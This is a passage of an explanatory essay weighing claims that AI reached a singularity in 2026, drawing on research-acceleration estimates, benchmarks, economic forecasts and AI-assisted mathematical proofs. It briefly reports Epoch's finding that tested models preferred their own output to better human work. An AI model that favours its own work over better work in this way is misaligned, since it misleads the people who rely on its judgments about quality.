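Nearly all of these people profit if others believe them. Musk's January interview appeared as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, and Electrek (2026) accused him of attaching Tesla to the excitement about AI while its car sales fell for a second year. In its letter, Stripe announced its largest acquisition, a company that routes requests between AI models. Stripe also argued that unpredictable times favour private companies, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took to mean that a stock-market listing was on hold indefinitely. Clark's fortune was $15.5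 billion in September. Altman has called building AI data centres the most expensive infrastructure project in history, and it needs investors who expect a great deal from AI.

Yet some of the same people want AI to advance more slowly or under stricter rules. Altman said he was not very confident that "full" recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that developers would need common limits on its speed and extent. He called this a regretful conclusion for "a natural-born tech accelerationist". In his lecture, Clark called for foresight and restraint. Hassabis has warned of a "race to the bottom" and asked for "smart regulation", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

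These calls make it less likely that the claims are only salesmanship, since a limit could cost the companies money. The claims could still be only salesmanship, because a shared limit would also hold back competitors, and companies can promote a product as powerful by warning that it may become too powerful.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought making such claims was part of a chief executive's job. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he objected that, as far as he knew, none of the speakers had defined the term. He went through several definitions and found that none applied. People could still switch AI off, they had not merged with computers, and no machine was close to the one Good had described. Hassabis and Stripe did explain what they meant, but a claim based on a definition as loose as "the era that we're in" is almost impossible to disprove.

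### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence for a feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

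A doubled pace is a large effect, but it means a year of progress takes six months, which isn't an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, where years of advances happen within months. METR's estimate also compares only two periods, so it doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. A single doubling is consistent with researchers having gained a better tool, after which progress could stay at the new rate, but also with each gain speeding up the next, in which case the pace should double again in less time.

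OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

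If such tasks made up all of OpenAI's research and agents did their share instantly, people would still have to do 54 per cent of the work, so research would go about 1.9 times as fast as without agents. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to complete 90 per cent of the work. The true effect could be larger, because people also use AI for the tasks they keep, or smaller, because research includes projects that last for months and staff may hand over the tasks that suit agents best.

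Anthropic's claim goes further than either measurement. Its safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In a securities filing on 10 November, ahead of a planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is a serious warning from a well-informed company, but it is a forecast. The filing also has to warn investors about risks, and the prospect of much faster research may attract buyers.

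Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on how much of the work machines must do for it to count. It has begun under Ord's broad definition, because AI already does part of the work of improving AI. In May, five months before he announced the singularity, Clark applied a much stricter standard, a system that trains a more powerful successor with no human involved. He put the chance of this at 30 per cent by 2027 and about 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers.

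In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that some programs already improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, has proposed changes to algorithms used to train its own language model. But Klainerman doubts that the remaining steps will be easy, and compares this progress with seventy years of attempts to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have produced many of the components, but reactions that work separately can fail when other compounds are present.

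This is a good reason not to assume that a collection of partial successes will soon run by itself. It's a weaker argument against an acceleration that still involves people, because an agent that does half of a researcher's tasks is already useful, unlike half a cell, which cannot reproduce.

### From faster research to a larger economy

If AI sped up research enough, the economy should eventually grow faster too. For Clark's lecture, Anthropic's economists estimated how large the American economy would be in 2030, and 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026) gives their figures.

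| Effect of AI | American GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None beyond normal growth | $33.5 trillion |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion |
| Extreme, with self-improving AI doing scientific research | $44.4 trillion |

In the extreme case, the economy would be growing by 15.4 per cent a year by about 2030, fast enough to double in under five years. That is still below the 26 per cent a year that Cotton-Barratt's definition of an economic singularity requires.

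Altman might not accept GDP as a test. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman expects AI to push prices down so far that GDP may fall while people become much richer. He and Clark could therefore see the same fall in GDP and disagree about whether the singularity had arrived.

### Has the future become unpredictable?

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

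These mistakes are big, but they are not what an event horizon should produce. Most people erred in the same direction, which a forecaster can correct for, and the people closest to the technology did best, though they also had some control over the outcome. If nobody could see ahead at all, the errors should fall on both sides, and insiders should do no better than the public. Forecasters misjudged how fast AI would improve more than what it would improve at. Todd's results can't test Vinge's claim directly, because they cover revenue and test scores, while Vinge was writing about a world shaped by superhuman minds.

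Mathematics surprised people more. Altman said in December that it would be hard to find an expert who had expected at the start of the year what models could do by its end. In APPSO's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he also admits that OpenAI's intuitions about its newest models are often wrong.

Still, some predictions were broadly right. Altman wrote in 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. In October, Klainerman called such confident predictions irresponsible. In November, two of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science were proved using AI.

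Altman proposes limiting AI so that people can "still understand and make good predictions about the future". Oddly, a limit that achieved this would keep humanity from crossing Vinge's horizon. Altman doesn't think the limit would have to last forever, because he expects people to become smarter too.

### Can a machine beat one person?

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can work out, without instructions, how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent, using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, according to Mowshowitz. The 30-point difference between Astra's scores shows that a result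 can depend heavily on the software around the model.

Paid work is a more practical test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

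In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Epoch's staff graded the work against that standard, giving Fable 5.2 an average of 82 per cent and Astra 65 per cent. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

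A model can average 82 per cent and still fail every task, just as a report can be mostly good but unfit to publish. The standards also differ, because the freelance index compares a model with one professional on a project that someone has already specified, while Epoch's staff often have to decide what is worth finding out. The models were worst at this kind of judgment.

In narrower fields, machines have begun to beat very good individuals. The programmer George Hotz wrote in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026) that Astra was the first model he had seen that often wrote small blocks of code better than he could. He said that a Google model now beat him at writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. He also had Fable 5.2 direct other models to build a server, and it performed better than anything he could have built in a limited time.

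The Epoch results alone show that the tested models don't meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. For a bet, Marcus had listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count in mid-2026, AI could do at most two. That count predates the autumn's models, but a machine that met Good's definition would have to do all ten.

### Two problems that had defeated everyone

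The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer, though irregularly, as numbers grow. A standard formula estimates how many there are up to any given number. Up to a trillion there are 37,607,912,018, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number, which for a trillion is a million. Bauschard (2026) recounts in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026.

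The other problem, known as VP versus VNP, is whether some calculations have no shortcut. The determinant and the permanent are both calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

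On 23 November, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that Valiant was right, and OpenAI released another about five hours later. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate a grid's permanent is not capped by any fixed power of the grid's size. Both come with versions that the proof checker Lean can verify, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The five-hour gap probably reflects a race to publish, but a single lucky run is unlikely to explain a result that two companies reached.

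These results are the best evidence so far that AI has passed the collective threshold in one field. The Riemann hypothesis stayed open even though generations of the best mathematicians attempted it. David Hilbert included it in his list of problems in 1900, and it has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. If the test is whether machines have helped to do what humanity tried and failed to do, they have passed it in pure mathematics.

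### How much of the work was human?

The machines learned from mathematics that people had written down over centuries. People also posed both problems, judged them important, and built Lean and much of its library of checked mathematics. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, surpassed human Go players without training on any human games.

A mathematician also worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. The proof shows that a person with Claude could do what no one could do without it, but not how well either would have done alone. By contrast, Google reported that its Cogentic system, a team of AI agents, posted six research papers in one day with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt.

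According to Klainerman, OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing for its Navier–Stokes result in September. This effort looks more like Solomonoff's artificial research community than Good's single ultraintelligent machine.

Klainerman mainly objects that mathematics is about more than proving theorems. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions. His ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians have mostly forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks AI has shown that it can do work like Abel's, but has not yet shown that it can do work like Galois's.

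He wrote this before the November proofs, which are only a partial answer to it. A proof may succeed through a new concept, a clever extension of old methods or an enormous calculation. Only a new concept would count directly against him, and mathematicians will learn whether the new proofs contain one by seeing what they can build on them. But his standard is very high, since few human mathematicians have done anything comparable to Galois's work.

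### From proofs to better AI

Bauschard argues that discoveries like these complete the loop, because some of them help to build better AI. One of his examples is OpenAI's October proof about multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that modern AI runs on. The proof lowers the best known exponent for how the work grows with matrix size from about 2.37 to 2.25, so doubling the size would multiply the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2.

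These rates describe what happens as matrices grow without limit. The methods behind earlier records have too much overhead to be useful on matrices of practical size, so a lower exponent does not by itself make AI cheaper to train. A routine improvement to the code that runs on AI chips can speed up AI research more than a major theorem does.

### Outside mathematics

Cryptography offers another way to compare AI with a whole profession. Most of the codes that protect the internet have no proof of security. People trust them because many experts have tried for decades to break them and failed. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind such codes, and they passed the details to the American government. Sanders reports that officials saw no immediate, widespread threat. Finding a weakness in a widely used code means seeing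 something that all those experts had missed, even if the weakness is not a complete break. According to APPSO, eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have since brought forward their move to new encryption to the first half of 2027.

Cryptography and mathematics suit machines because a computer can often check an answer quickly and the work needs no laboratory. Progress in other fields depends on evidence that takes longer to gather. In September, Insilico Medicine gave a lung-disease drug it had created with generative AI to the first patient in a new trial. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks, and a more intelligent drug designer would not shorten that time.

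Altman expects big progress in biology and medicine next. But in December he said he had no strong intuition for how much AI would slow down once it had to wait for data from the physical world, and that experts had given him very different answers.
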